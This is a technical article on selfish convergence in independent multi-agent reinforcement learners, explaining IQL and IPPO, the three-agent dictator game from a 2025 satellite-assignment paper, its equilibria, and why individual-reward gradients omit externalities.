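# Selfish convergence in independent multi-agent learners

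## What is an independent learner, and what counts as selfish convergence?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts toward the actions that have earned the most. An independent learner learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Selfish convergence occurs when a group of independent learners settles on joint behaviour that benefits one agent but reduces the others' total reward by more than that agent gains. A three-agent "dictator" experiment published in 2025 reliably produced selfish convergence with two standard algorithms, independent Q-learning (IQL) and independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO).

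### Games, returns and equilibria

The usual model of such an environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and every agent picks an action. The combination of all the agents' actions, called the joint action, determines the probabilities of the next state s′ and the reward rᵢ that each agent i receives. An agent's policy πᵢ gives the probability of each of its actions in each situation, and the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) is the list of all n agents' policies.

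Agents maximise reward over time. The expected return of agent i is

Uᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + … ]

where rᵢ(t) is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value; at γ = 0.99 it counts for about nine tenths. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, stress that γ belongs to the statement of the problem and is not a setting to tune. A different γ makes a different policy the best one.

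The smallest Markov game has one state and ends after one step. The textbook's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs below. Each cell gives agent 1's reward, then agent 2's, then the total.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 (total −2) | −5, 0 (total −5) |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −5 (total −5) | −3, −3 (total −6) |

The joint optimum is the joint policy with the highest total return over all agents, which here is mutual cooperation, with a total of −2. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent gains 1 by switching to defection. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches back to cooperation falls from −3 to −5. It is the only equilibrium when the game is played once, and it has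 the worst total in the table. The cause is an externality, an effect of one agent's action on the others' returns that is not part of the agent's own reward. The first agent to defect gains 1 and lowers its partner's return by 4.

In longer games, the definition of Nash equilibrium stays the same, except that returns replace single rewards. (A stricter version, Markov-perfect equilibrium, requires a best response in every state, including states that play never reaches.) The joint optimum maximizes total return regardless of how fairly it is divided, so returns of 1 and 5 score as well as returns of 3 and 3.

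### What the two algorithms compute

Q-learning keeps a running estimate, Q, of the return that follows from taking a given action in a given state and choosing well afterwards. In IQL each agent keeps its own estimates, and after every step agent i corrects one of them:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α [ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, ·) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state) and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old estimate.

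The estimate has entries only for agent i's own actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 keeps two numbers, one for cooperating and one for defecting, although the game has four outcomes. The formula also leaves out the other agents' rewards. The method's main attraction is that each agent has so few values to learn. A central learner that valued every joint action would have to consider 216 of them with three agents and six actions each, as Albrecht and colleagues count, and 7,776 with five agents. An independent learner considers six in either case.

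IPPO adjusts the policy directly. Each agent has an actor, a neural network that outputs action probabilities, and a critic, which predicts the return to expect from the current observation. The advantage Âᵢ estimates how much better the chosen action turned out than the critic predicted. Let ρᵢ be the probability of that action under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that gathered the data. Agent i then maximises

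Lᵢ = E[ min( ρᵢ Âᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ ) ]

A positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. The clip function keeps ρᵢ within ε of 1, so a larger change in one update brings no further benefit. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) set ε to 0.2 in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, which removed any benefit from making a good action more than 20% more likely in one update. Clipping also lets the algorithm make several passes over the same batch of experience, which *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) notes as an advantage over simpler actor-critic methods.

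In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), agent i computes its advantage estimate Âᵢ from its own observation, critic and individual reward, without using the other agents' actions or returns. If an action earns agent i one point and makes its neighbours lose four, Âᵢ reflects only the one point agent i gained.

### Why the environment seems to move

With a single agent, Q-learning provably converges to an optimal policy in any finite environment whose rules stay fixed, given enough exploration and a suitable learning rate. Several learners break the condition about fixed rules. For two agents, the transition probabilities that agent 1 in effect faces are

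T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over agent 2's actions a₂.

The game's rules T never change, but π₂ changes as agent 2 learns, and T₁ changes with it. This is called non-stationarity. The same action in the same state leads to different results later in training, for reasons agent 1 does not observe.

Under the payoff table, if agent 2 cooperates with probability p, cooperation is worth 4p − 5 to agent 1 and defection is worth 3p − 3. Early on, when agent 2 chooses at random, these values are −3 and −1.5. Once agent 2 always defects, they are −5 and −3. Agent 1 has to keep updating its estimates as the values change, but defection is always worth 2 − p more, so an agent with perfect estimates would still defect. Real estimates lag behind the true values, and the lag can favour either action. Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes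 (2010) of an idealised IQL with very small learning steps. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, its behaviour could become chaotic and never settle, with average rewards above those of mutual defection.

Deep versions of IQL make the problem worse by storing past transitions in a replay buffer and training on them repeatedly. The textbook gives the example of a chess player whose weak opening wins until the opponent learns the reply. The old wins stay in the buffer, so training on them continues to favour the opening. IPPO is less prone to this fault because it learns from games its current policy has just played. Both methods still have trouble distinguishing bad luck from a partner's random exploration. This is one source of relative overgeneralisation, in which a learner prefers actions that do well on average against partners who are still exploring.

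### The reward and the network are separate choices

"Independent" describes the learner, not its reward, so rᵢ in the formulas above can be either an individual reward or a team reward. An individual reward counts only what the agent itself obtains. A team reward is one number, usually the sum over all agents, that every agent receives. In a foraging game, for example, a team reward might give every agent 1 for each item collected, while an individual reward would go only to the agents who helped collect it.

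Researchers use the same names, such as independent Q-learning (IQL), whether agents share a joint reward or each receive their own. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs IQL on a joint reward, and *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) even describes IQL as a method whose agents try to maximise a joint reward. The pseudocode in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses a separate reward for each agent.

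Choosing shared rather than individual rewards can change which action is best. If both prisoners receive the total reward from each cell, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation drops from −2 to −5, and cooperation becomes the better action whatever the partner does. But individual rewards don't always set agents against each other. Albrecht and colleagues trained two IQL agents on individual rewards in a grid with one item that a single agent could collect and another that needed both. Neither agent could do well by hurting the other, and the pair learned the optimal joint policy faster than a central learner did.

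Many "independent" experiments also use parameter sharing, in which all the agents have the same weights in the actor, the critic or both, and every agent's experience updates those weights. In a small foraging task in the textbook, sharing shortened training and left the final return about the same. However, agents with identical weights respond identically to identical observations. Adding each agent's number to its observation allows different roles in principle, but the network may lack the capacity to represent several distinct strategies.

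Agents can share network weights without sharing rewards. The training loss sums the agents' separate objectives and weights each action by the advantage of the agent that chose it. With individual rewards, that advantage therefore leaves out the harm the action does to other agents. The label "IPPO" alone doesn't specify whether agents share rewards or a network. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) describes IPPO as PPO applied to each agent with shared parameters, whereas *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon prices and the power sector, trains a separate actor and critic for every agent.

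### From benchmark to standard baseline

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) used independent Q-learners as the benchmark for agents that cooperate. The agents were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid, and only those that made a capture received the reward for it. When one hunter could capture prey alone, hunters that shared policies or experience learned faster than independent hunters but ended up performing no better. When a capture took two hunters, independent hunters could not tell whether a partner was near or far, and both failed if they chased different prey. Hunters that could sense each other learned slowly at first because they had more situations to learn about, but they ended up performing much better than the independent hunters.

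Independent learning thus entered the field as a baseline, and Tan outperformed it on joint tasks. It stayed in use because it was simple and scaled well. Its reputation rose in 2020, when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on 16 maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of units fights the game's built-in opponent. They compared it with, among others, MAPPO, a similar algorithm whose critic receives the full state of the game during training. On the "corridor" map, IPPO's median win rate was 80%, against a reported 0% for MAPPO. On another hard map it was 60% against 9%, and on easy maps both won nearly every game. Without clipping, the independent learner did poorly on all six maps where they tested it, and lowering the learning rate did not compensate. They hypothesized that clipping lessens some forms of non-stationarity.

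All the units in those experiments shared their networks and received a team reward, so no unit could gain at its team's expense. The results are good evidence that agents can coordinate while ignoring one another's actions, but they don't show what happens when agents' interests conflict.

IPPO is still in common use. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) calls it a "strong, commonly used baseline" for general-sum games, where agents' rewards can differ in any way. It does not consistently beat MAPPO. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, IPPO came out ahead in three scenarios and the order varied in the others. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents redistribute resources among the centres of a service network, MAPPO finished with an average return of −5.68 and IPPO with −17.81. IQL has performed less well. IPPO outperformed it on most of the StarCraft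 maps, and in several *TABX* scenarios IQL trailed QMIX, a method that learns a team value from the agents' individual ones. Findings of selfish behaviour in IPPO agents therefore apply to a method in current use, while IQL serves more as a simple reference point.

### Three meanings of "greedy"

Tan wrote of "greedy learning hunters", and the word still causes confusion, because researchers use it for three unrelated things.

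In Q-learning, the greedy action is the one with the highest current value estimate. An IQL agent typically takes it on most steps and acts at random on the rest. This rule only turns estimates into actions, and agents follow it whether their reward is individual or shared by the team.

"Greedy" can also mean myopic, which is maximising the immediate reward while ignoring later states, as an agent does when γ is close to 0. A myopic agent with a team reward may act generously towards its partners, as long as the benefit is immediate.

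The remaining meaning is self-interested. A self-interested agent maximises its own return and gives no weight to anyone else's. It may be very patient. With γ near 1, it can give up reward for many steps to reach a position where it gains at the others' expense.

Selfish convergence occurs when independent learners with individual rewards settle on a joint policy whose total return is below the joint optimum because each agent pursues its own return and ignores the effect on others. In the simplest case, one agent ends up better off than it would be at the joint optimum, and the rest lose more than it gains. Mutual defection also qualifies, even though both agents end up worse off, because each switch to defection lowers the partner's return by more than it raises the defector's. An unequal outcome with the highest possible total does not qualify, and neither does a coordination failure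 in a team that shares one reward. If the selfish outcome is also a Nash equilibrium under the individual rewards, meaning that no agent can improve its own return by changing only its own policy, it is a greedy equilibrium.

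## What happened in the three-agent dictator experiment?

The dictator experiment was the first test in *Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Satellite Assignment Problems* (Holder, Jaques and Mesbahi, 2025), a paper on how to decide which satellite in a large constellation should serve which region of the Earth. Before simulating hundreds of satellites, Holder and colleagues tried their algorithm, REDA (RL-Enabled Distributed Assignment), on a game small enough to solve by hand. They ran IQL, IPPO and one other standard method on the same game.

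The game is a small case of an assignment problem, in which each agent takes one task, no two agents take the same task, and the aim is the highest total benefit. When the benefits are known and fixed, computers easily solve even very large cases, using methods derived from one that Harold Kuhn published in 1955. Satellites face a harder version, the sequential assignment problem, in which the matching repeats at every time step and each choice changes what later choices are worth. For example, a satellite spends time and energy turning towards a new region.

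Holder and colleagues expected problems with both team and individual rewards. With hundreds of agents, a team reward carries little information about what any one agent's action contributed. An individual reward gives a much clearer signal, but it gives a satellite no incentive to leave a valuable task to a neighbour better placed to do it. They designed the dictator game to test whether REDA could avoid the second problem.

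### The rules

The environment has three agents, three tasks and three states. At each step every agent picks a task and collects a benefit that depends on the state. Agent 1 is the "dictator" because its choice alone sets the next state. If it picks task 2, the next state is state 2. Each column below shows one of the three benefit matrices, listing each agent's benefits for tasks 1, 2 and 3 in order.

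| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 2, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 3 |
| **Agent 2** | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0 |
| **Agent 3** | 3, 0, 2 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0 |

In state 1, every agent has one task worth 3 to it and another worth 2. In the other two states, agents 2 and 3 can earn at most 0.1 per step, while agent 1 still has a task worth 3. Choosing that task also keeps the system in the same state, because task 2 leads to state 2 and task 3 leads to state 3. Agent 1, the dictator, can therefore keep the others in a low-reward state indefinitely without reducing its own reward.

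IQL and IPPO cannot guarantee that agents pick different tasks, so the experiment allowed duplicates and had agents on the same task split its benefit. Two agents on the same task each get half of what they would get from it alone, so if agents 1 and 3 both pick task 1 in state 1, they get 1 and 1.5 instead of 2 and 3.

### Ten steps under each policy

An episode lasts ten steps. In the joint policy (1, 2, 3), agent 1 always picks task 1, agent 2 always picks task 2 and agent 3 always picks task 3. Starting from state 1, this policy gives each agent a reward of 2 per step and keeps the state at 1, so the group's total reward is 6 per step and 60 per episode. Holder and colleagues describe this policy as optimal.

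The greedy joint policy is (2, 3, 1), in which every agent takes the task that gives it a reward of 3 in state 1. The group earns 9 on the first step. Agent 1's choice then moves the game to state 2, where the same three tasks give rewards of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The group earns 3.2 on each of the remaining nine steps, for a total of 9 + 9 × 3.2 = 37.8.

| Joint policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
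|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 30 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 37.8 |
| Difference | +10 | −16.1 | −16.1 | −22.2 |

Agent 1, the dictator, gains 10, while the other two agents lose 32.2 between them, about 3.2 for every point the dictator gains. These losses take time to appear. On the first step, all three agents earn more than they would under (1, 2, 3), and after two steps the greedy group is still slightly ahead, with a total of 12.2 against 12. After three steps it is behind, 15.4 to 18, and the gap grows by 2.8 with each further step.

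The maximum of 60 applies only to fixed policies. A group that could use the step number would earn 54 + 9 = 63 by playing (1, 2, 3) nine times and then (2, 3, 1) on the last step, when its actions can no longer worsen a later state. This makes little difference to the comparison, because the greedy policy earns far less than either total.

### What the algorithms learned

Holder and colleagues ran each algorithm five times, for 50,000 steps. The third standard method was COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). Its agents receive a team reward, and a central critic, used only in training, takes all their actions as input. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* describes COMA as adding counterfactual reasoning to the advantage calculation, so that an agent's credit depends on how the joint reward would have differed if that agent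 had acted differently.

The experiment also included a baseline that learns nothing. Holder's (2024) master's thesis, *Sequential Assignment Problems and Their Application to Task Allocation in Satellite Constellations*, covers the same experiment and describes this baseline as a greedy approach. The baseline applies an assignment solver to the current benefits at every step and ignores the future. The table lists the joint policy for each method and the return that follows from the benefit matrices.

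| Method | Reward | Who picks the tasks | Joint policy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | individual | each agent | (2, 3, 1) | 37.8 |
| IPPO | individual | each agent | (2, 3, 1) | 37.8 |
| COMA | team | each agent | (1, 3, 1) | 55 |
| REDA | individual | a solver | (1, 2, 3) | 60 |
| Greedy solver | none | a solver | (2, 3, 1) | 37.8 |

IQL and IPPO "reliably converge" to the greedy policy, in the authors' words. No agent can gain by being the only one to deviate from it. The two algorithms learn very differently, so their agreement is unlikely to come from a fault peculiar to one of them.

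Under COMA, the dictator, agent 1, kept doing task 1, so the group stayed in state 1. But agent 3 also did task 1, and nobody did task 2. The group earned 5.5 points a step, of which agent 2 received 3, agent 3 received 1.5 and the dictator received 1, or 10 over the episode. The authors suggest that COMA could not determine which of agents 1 and 3 should do task 1. Whatever the cause, the shortfall is a coordination failure under a team reward, not selfish convergence.

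Five runs are limited evidence that the result would recur. If the true chance of reaching the greedy policy were only 55%, all five runs would still reach it about one time in twenty. The payoffs are better evidence, because agent 1 earns more from task 2 than from task 1 at every step in states 1 and 2. No later work appears to have reused the environment, although some papers on many-agent coordination, such as *Oryx* (2025), cite the paper that introduced it.

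### What the comparison leaves open

Holder writes that the experimenters expected this selfish outcome because IQL and IPPO use independent rewards. They designed the game to show a weakness that REDA avoids, and its payoffs clearly favour selfish behaviour by the dictator. They reported no variants with a smaller gain for the dictator or less harm to the others, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the incentive must be before learners act selfishly.

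No run of the dictator experiment gave IQL or IPPO a team reward. COMA had one, but it also had a central critic and a different learning rule, so its result can't isolate the effect of the reward. The missing comparison matters because the paper cites the success of independent agents in cooperative games as a reason one might try individual rewards, but IPPO's wins in StarCraft, which it cites, came with a team reward.

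IQL and IPPO also used parameter sharing, with one value network for all three IQL agents and one policy for all three IPPO agents. Under (2, 3, 1) the agents still pick three different tasks in the same state, so the network must have received some input that distinguished one agent from another. If each agent had its own network, the result might have been slower to appear or less regular.

Behaviour alone also can't show whether selfishness or myopia produced the IQL and IPPO results, because with these payoffs both lead to the same choices. In state 1, the greedy assignment, (2, 3, 1), gives the group the highest immediate total, with 9 points against 6. The greedy solver picks it because it maximises the three agents' combined immediate payoff, weighting them equally and ignoring later steps. It picks the same assignment in state 2, where the highest immediate total is 3.2. Its return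 matches that of IQL and IPPO to the decimal, although it isn't selfish.

A small change to the game would distinguish a myopic dictator from a patient, self-interested one. Suppose task 2 gave agent 1 no reward in state 1 but still gave it 3 in state 2. Over ten steps, a myopic dictator would stay on task 1 and collect 20, while a patient one would accept one step without reward to reach state 2 and collect 27. In the actual game, task 2 gives agent 1 the highest reward both immediately and later, so patience makes no difference to its choice.

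Knowing the discount factor would help explain the learners' choice, but Holder and colleagues give a value only for the satellite runs, 0.99. If the dictator runs used the same value, the learners valued later rewards almost fully, and a short-sighted objective could not explain their choice. The group as a whole does better under (1, 2, 3) than under (2, 3, 1) at any discount factor above about 0.52, so the greedy policy is bad for the group at any commonly used setting.

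### How REDA reaches the optimum

REDA keeps individual rewards but takes the choice of task away from the agents. Each agent i learns a value Qᵢ(oᵢ, j), which is the return it can expect from taking task j now, given its observation oᵢ. REDA collects these values into a matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each task, and an assignment solver picks

x = argmax Σᵢ Qᵢ(oᵢ, xᵢ), over all assignments that give every agent a different task.

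The agents carry out the assignment, and each receives the benefit of its own task. REDA then moves each value towards a target:

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(o′ᵢ, x′ᵢ)

Here x′ᵢ is the task that the solver would assign to agent i in the next state. The IQL update instead uses max Qᵢ(s′, ·), the value of the task that would be best for agent i. An IQL agent therefore estimates the value of its tasks as if it will keep choosing for itself, while a REDA agent does so as if the solver will keep choosing for the group.

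In the dictator game, this difference reverses which task agent 1 values more. In state 1, with ten steps left and no discounting, an IQL agent with accurate estimates values task 2 at 30 and task 1 at 29. The 29 comes from taking 2 points now and switching to task 2 for the other nine steps. Under REDA, if the solver already follows (1, 2, 3), task 1 is worth 20 to agent 1 and task 2 is worth only 19. Task 2 gives agent 1 3 points now but nothing on the next step, because the solver sends it back to task 1 from state 2. It then gets 2 points on each of the last eight steps. Agents 2 and 3 also value their tasks at 20 in (1, 2, 3) and 19 in (2, 3, 1). The totals are 60 for (1, 2, 3) and 57 for (2, 3, 1), so the solver stays with (1, 2, 3).

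Adding up individual values is strictly correct only for the assignment that the current policy already makes. The value of task 3 to agent 2 depends on where agent 1's simultaneous choice sends the game, but agent 2's estimate doesn't take that choice as an input. Holder and colleagues acknowledge the approximation and argue that it is reasonable if the policy changes slowly. In the dictator game the possible error is small. If agent 2's estimate assumed that agent 1 would stay on task 1, it would be 21 instead of 19, and (2, 3, 1) would add up to 59, still less than 60.

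To explore, REDA follows the greedy solver with probability ε and otherwise adds random noise to the value matrix before solving. The greedy solver provides sensible early experience, which random assignments rarely would in a large problem. In the dictator game, that experience comes from the same policy that IQL and IPPO get stuck on. Once ε reached zero at step 10,000, REDA's return rose almost immediately to the maximum.

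The agents can run the solver without a central computer, either by sending one another their values and each computing the same assignment, or by bidding for tasks in an auction with their neighbours. According to the paper, agent 1 cannot exaggerate the value of task 2 to win it in either case, because training pushes its estimates towards the rewards it actually receives and gives it no credit for winning a task. This argument depends on how the agents are trained, so it would not cover satellites whose owners could alter the values they report.

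The experiment was meant to test whether REDA encourages unselfish behaviour. Holder's thesis states more precisely that REDA can "force each agent to select" a task that benefits the group. The agents still learn only from their own rewards, but they no longer decide what to do. REDA's success therefore shows that the values learned by self-interested agents can support a good joint decision, but not that the agents would make that decision themselves.

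REDA works only when the total reward is the sum of the agents' rewards and each agent's reward depends only on the state and its own task. The second condition fails when satellites' beams interfere with one another. The basic method also requires that each agent do one task at a time and that no task need more than one agent.

### 324 satellites and 450 tasks

The paper's main experiment simulates 324 satellites in 18 orbital planes, at an altitude of 550 km, with 450 tasks scattered over the Earth to represent internet users. About a quarter of the tasks have priority 5 and the rest have priority 1. A task's benefit grows with its priority and shrinks as the satellite moves away from it. Switching to a new task in view carries a penalty of 0.5.

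Each satellite also has a battery that starts at 1, loses 0.2 whenever the satellite works on a task in view, and gains 0.1 whenever it does not. Over an episode of 100 steps, a satellite can therefore work only about a third of the time. If its battery runs out, it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Each satellite sees information about its ten best tasks and ten neighbouring satellites. It can choose one of those ten tasks or an eleventh action that normally lets it recharge.

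Holder and colleagues again ran each method five times. They gave IQL the same greedy warm-up as REDA but started IPPO from scratch, because imitating the greedy solver hadn't helped it. They left out COMA because its central critic would have had to evaluate joint assignments of hundreds of satellites. REDA earned the most reward, about 20% more than IQL according to Holder. The conventional planner HAAL (Handover Aware Assignment with Lookahead), which plans a few steps ahead, kept satellites on steady assignments but ran their batteries down well before the end. IQL and IPPO managed the batteries, so they did learn to give up immediate benefit for later benefit.

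Without further training, the REDA policy still beat the greedy solvers on a constellation of 1,008 satellites with 1,008 tasks. On a constellation of more than 4,000 satellites, about the size of Starlink, it did significantly worse than a greedy solver that avoided emptying batteries. Satellites there had far more than ten tasks in view, so the action that should have recharged them sometimes assigned them a real task and drained their batteries instead.

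The main failure of IQL and IPPO in this environment was crowding, in which several satellites chose the same task. No satellite acted as the dictator, since a satellite's choices affect its own battery and switching costs but can't push the whole constellation into a worse state. Satellites harm each other by competing for tasks, and the harm comes from many small decisions.

Crowding can result from self-interest, since an individual reward gives a satellite little reason to leave a high-priority task to a neighbour. It can also result from poor coordination, when neighbouring satellites that share a network and see similar surroundings pick the same task even though each would earn more by going elsewhere. The satellite experiment doesn't separate these causes. REDA had no conflicts, but its solver always assigns agents different tasks, so some of its lead over IQL may come from that rule.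 The rule cannot explain REDA's advantage in the dictator game, because the greedy policy (2, 3, 1) already gives every agent a different task.

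## Is the greedy outcome a learning error or an equilibrium?

IQL and IPPO settled on the greedy policy (2, 3, 1), which earns the group 37.8 when a fixed policy could earn 60. Either the algorithms failed to find a policy change that would have earned one agent more while the others kept theirs, or no such change existed and the greedy policy is a Nash equilibrium. Holder and colleagues call always choosing task 2 the "greedy optimal policy for agent 1", but they don't work out the game's equilibria. The calculation below is new and uses only their published benefit matrices and their rule that agents on the same task split its benefit.

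### Solving the game state by state

Suppose the game goes on forever, every agent discounts later rewards by γ, and each agent's policy is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state.

In state 2, agent 2 can get a reward only from task 3. That reward is 0.1, or a share of 0.1 if other agents choose the task too. Likewise, agent 3 can get a reward only from task 1. Neither agent affects the next state, so neither loses any later reward by taking its 0.1 now. Whatever the others do, agent 2 does best on task 3 and agent 3 does best on task 1.

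Agent 1 then has task 2 to itself and earns 3. Its choice also keeps the game in state 2, where it can earn 3 again. No agent can ever earn more than 3 in a step, so agent 1's return from state 2, 3/(1−γ), is the highest possible. State 3 works the same way, except that agent 1 takes task 3 while agents 2 and 3 take tasks 1 and 2.

In state 1, agent 1 can cooperate by choosing task 1. If it always does so, it earns at most 2 a step, or 2/(1−γ) in total. It can also defect by choosing task 2. The worst that can happen is that agent 2 is on task 2 as well, so that agent 1 gets only half of the 3. (Agent 3 earns nothing from task 2 and always has something better to do.) From the next step on, agent 1 is in state 2 and earns 3 a step. Defection is therefore worth at least

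1.5 + 3γ/(1−γ)

This is more than 2/(1−γ) whenever γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.9 the two values are 28.5 and 20, and at γ = 0.99 they are 298.5 and 200.

A dictator with γ above 1/3 therefore takes task 2 in state 1, whatever the others do. Agent 2 would get only 1 by sharing task 2 with the dictator and at least 1.5 from task 3, so it takes task 3. Agent 3 would get 1 by sharing task 3 and 3 by having task 1 to itself, so it takes task 1. The result is (2, 3, 1), the policy that IQL and IPPO learned. Each of these choices is strictly better than its alternatives, so no agent would randomise.

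With an infinite horizon and γ above 1/3, the greedy outcome is thus the only stationary Markov-perfect equilibrium. Such an equilibrium requires a best response in every state, including those that play never reaches. *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (2022) uses the term as another name for a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, and focuses on games in which one player's actions determine the transitions. The dictator game is one such game.

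Below γ = 1/3, cooperation can be stable too. If the agents are playing (1, 2, 3) in state 1 and agent 1 moves to task 2, it has to share the task with agent 2, so its reward immediately drops from 2 to 1.5. The payoff from defecting comes later, so a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not accept the loss. Patience therefore undermines cooperation here, although it often helps in other settings. Patient agents can settle only on the greedy policy in state 1, while short-sighted agents could settle on either.

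The actual episodes lasted ten steps. If policies can also depend on the step number, working backwards from the last step, without discounting or randomisation, gives two paths on which every agent responds best at every step. The agents can be greedy throughout, or they can play (1, 2, 3) on the first step and be greedy from then on. The second path earns the group 40.6, only slightly more than the 37.8 from being greedy throughout.

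### A threat that would protect cooperation

If the game always starts in state 1, it has at least one other Nash equilibrium besides the greedy policy. Suppose the joint policy is (1, 2, 3) in all three states, so each agent always stays on its own task. If agent 1 switches to task 2, it shares the task with agent 2 and gets 1.5 in state 1 and at every later step. If it heads for state 3 instead, it earns nothing on the way and then gets 1.5 from sharing task 3 with agent 3. Both are worse than the 2 it gets from task 1. Agents 2 and 3 also have no reason to switch, since each earns 2 and would get 1.5 by joining another agent's task.

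No agent can gain by changing only its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and its outcome is the joint optimum. But it depends on agents 2 and 3 being ready to block agent 1 in states that play never reaches. In state 2, agent 2 earns nothing from task 2 but could earn 0.05 a step from task 3, which it would share with agent 3. If agent 2 blocked agent 1 there, it would give up that 0.05 a step for as long as agent 1 stayed. Agent 3 would likewise give up 0.05 a step, its half of task 2, by blocking agent 1 in state 3. Game theorists call this kind of threat non-credible, and a Markov-perfect equilibrium excludes it because blocking is not a best response once the game is in state 2.

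Exploration also weakens the threat. While agent 1 is trying out actions, it sometimes takes the game to state 2. Agent 2 tries task 3 there, receives 0.1 or a share of it, and shifts towards that task. Its update does not account for the value of deterring agent 1. Once agent 2 has left task 2, agent 1 can collect the full 3.

Blocking can be worthwhile if policies depend on history. Suppose agents 2 and 3 keep to tasks 2 and 3 in every state, agent 1 always returns to task 1 after straying, and everyone switches permanently to the greedy policy if agent 2 or 3 ever leaves its task. In state 2, agent 2 would now give up 0.05 for one step to get back to 2 per step. If γ is at least 3/4, no agent gains by departing from this plan at any point, even after a deviation. The plan requires agents to observe and remember one another's actions, but Holder and colleagues describe simple feed-forward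 networks with no memory.

Folk theorems show that such history-dependent equilibria are common. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) notes that most games of reasonable complexity have infinitely many Nash equilibria. In the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one equilibrium is for both players to defect unconditionally. Another is for both to play tit-for-tat, where each copies the other's last move, and this gives both players more. So learners that have reached an equilibrium have not necessarily reached a good one.

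### The missing gradient term

The dictator game is one case of a general problem with learning from individual rewards, and a smaller game shows it in a few lines. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 2. Agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Agent 1's expected return is

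U₁ = pq − p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2q − p

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. By symmetry, U₂ = 2p − q, and the total payoff is p + q.

Policy-gradient methods change a policy in the direction that raises the return. Agent 1 controls only p, and a small increase in p has these effects:

| Return | Change per unit increase in p |
|---|---|
| Agent 1's own | −1 |
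| Agent 2's | +2 |
| Total | +1 |

An independent learner with an individual reward follows the −1 and reduces p. A learner that followed the total would increase it. In general, if θᵢ stands for the parameters of agent i's policy, the gradient of the total return is

∂(U₁ + … + Uₙ)/∂θᵢ = ∂Uᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σ ∂Uⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over the other agents j.

The independent learner uses only ∂Uᵢ/∂θᵢ, so its update omits the externality, which is the sum of ∂Uⱼ/∂θᵢ over the other agents j. Q-learning doesn't compute a policy gradient, but its updates also omit the effect on other agents.

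Suppose both agents start by cooperating with probability 0.5, which gives each an expected return of 0.5, and both take a gradient step that lowers this probability by 0.1. Each agent's own step adds 0.1 to its return, but the other's step subtracts 0.2, so both returns fall to 0.4. After five steps, both agents always defect and both returns are 0, even though each agent followed the correct gradient of its own return at every step.

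More data, a larger network or a smaller learning rate would not help, because each would only bring agent 1's estimate closer to the true value of −1. The problem therefore differs from noise and non-stationarity, which also affect independent learners and can lead an agent away from what is best even for itself.

In the dictator game, the missing term is large. At γ = 0.99, moving from (1, 2, 3) to the greedy policy raises agent 1's discounted return from 200 to 300 and lowers the combined return of agents 2 and 3 from 400 to about 26. Agent 1's learning signal includes its own gain of 100 but not the other agents' loss of about 374.

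### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The equilibrium calculation shows where the learners could converge, but not that they will. Several theorems address whether policy-gradient methods converge to an equilibrium, but most assume a finite game in which each agent stores a separate probability for every action in every state, so they don't strictly cover IPPO with neural networks.

With a single agent, if every state has some chance of being visited, a policy that no small change can improve is the best policy overall. This property is called gradient domination. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) extends it to several agents in a weaker form that holds for each agent only while the others' policies stay fixed. The stationary points of independent gradient ascent are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria, which need not be joint optima.

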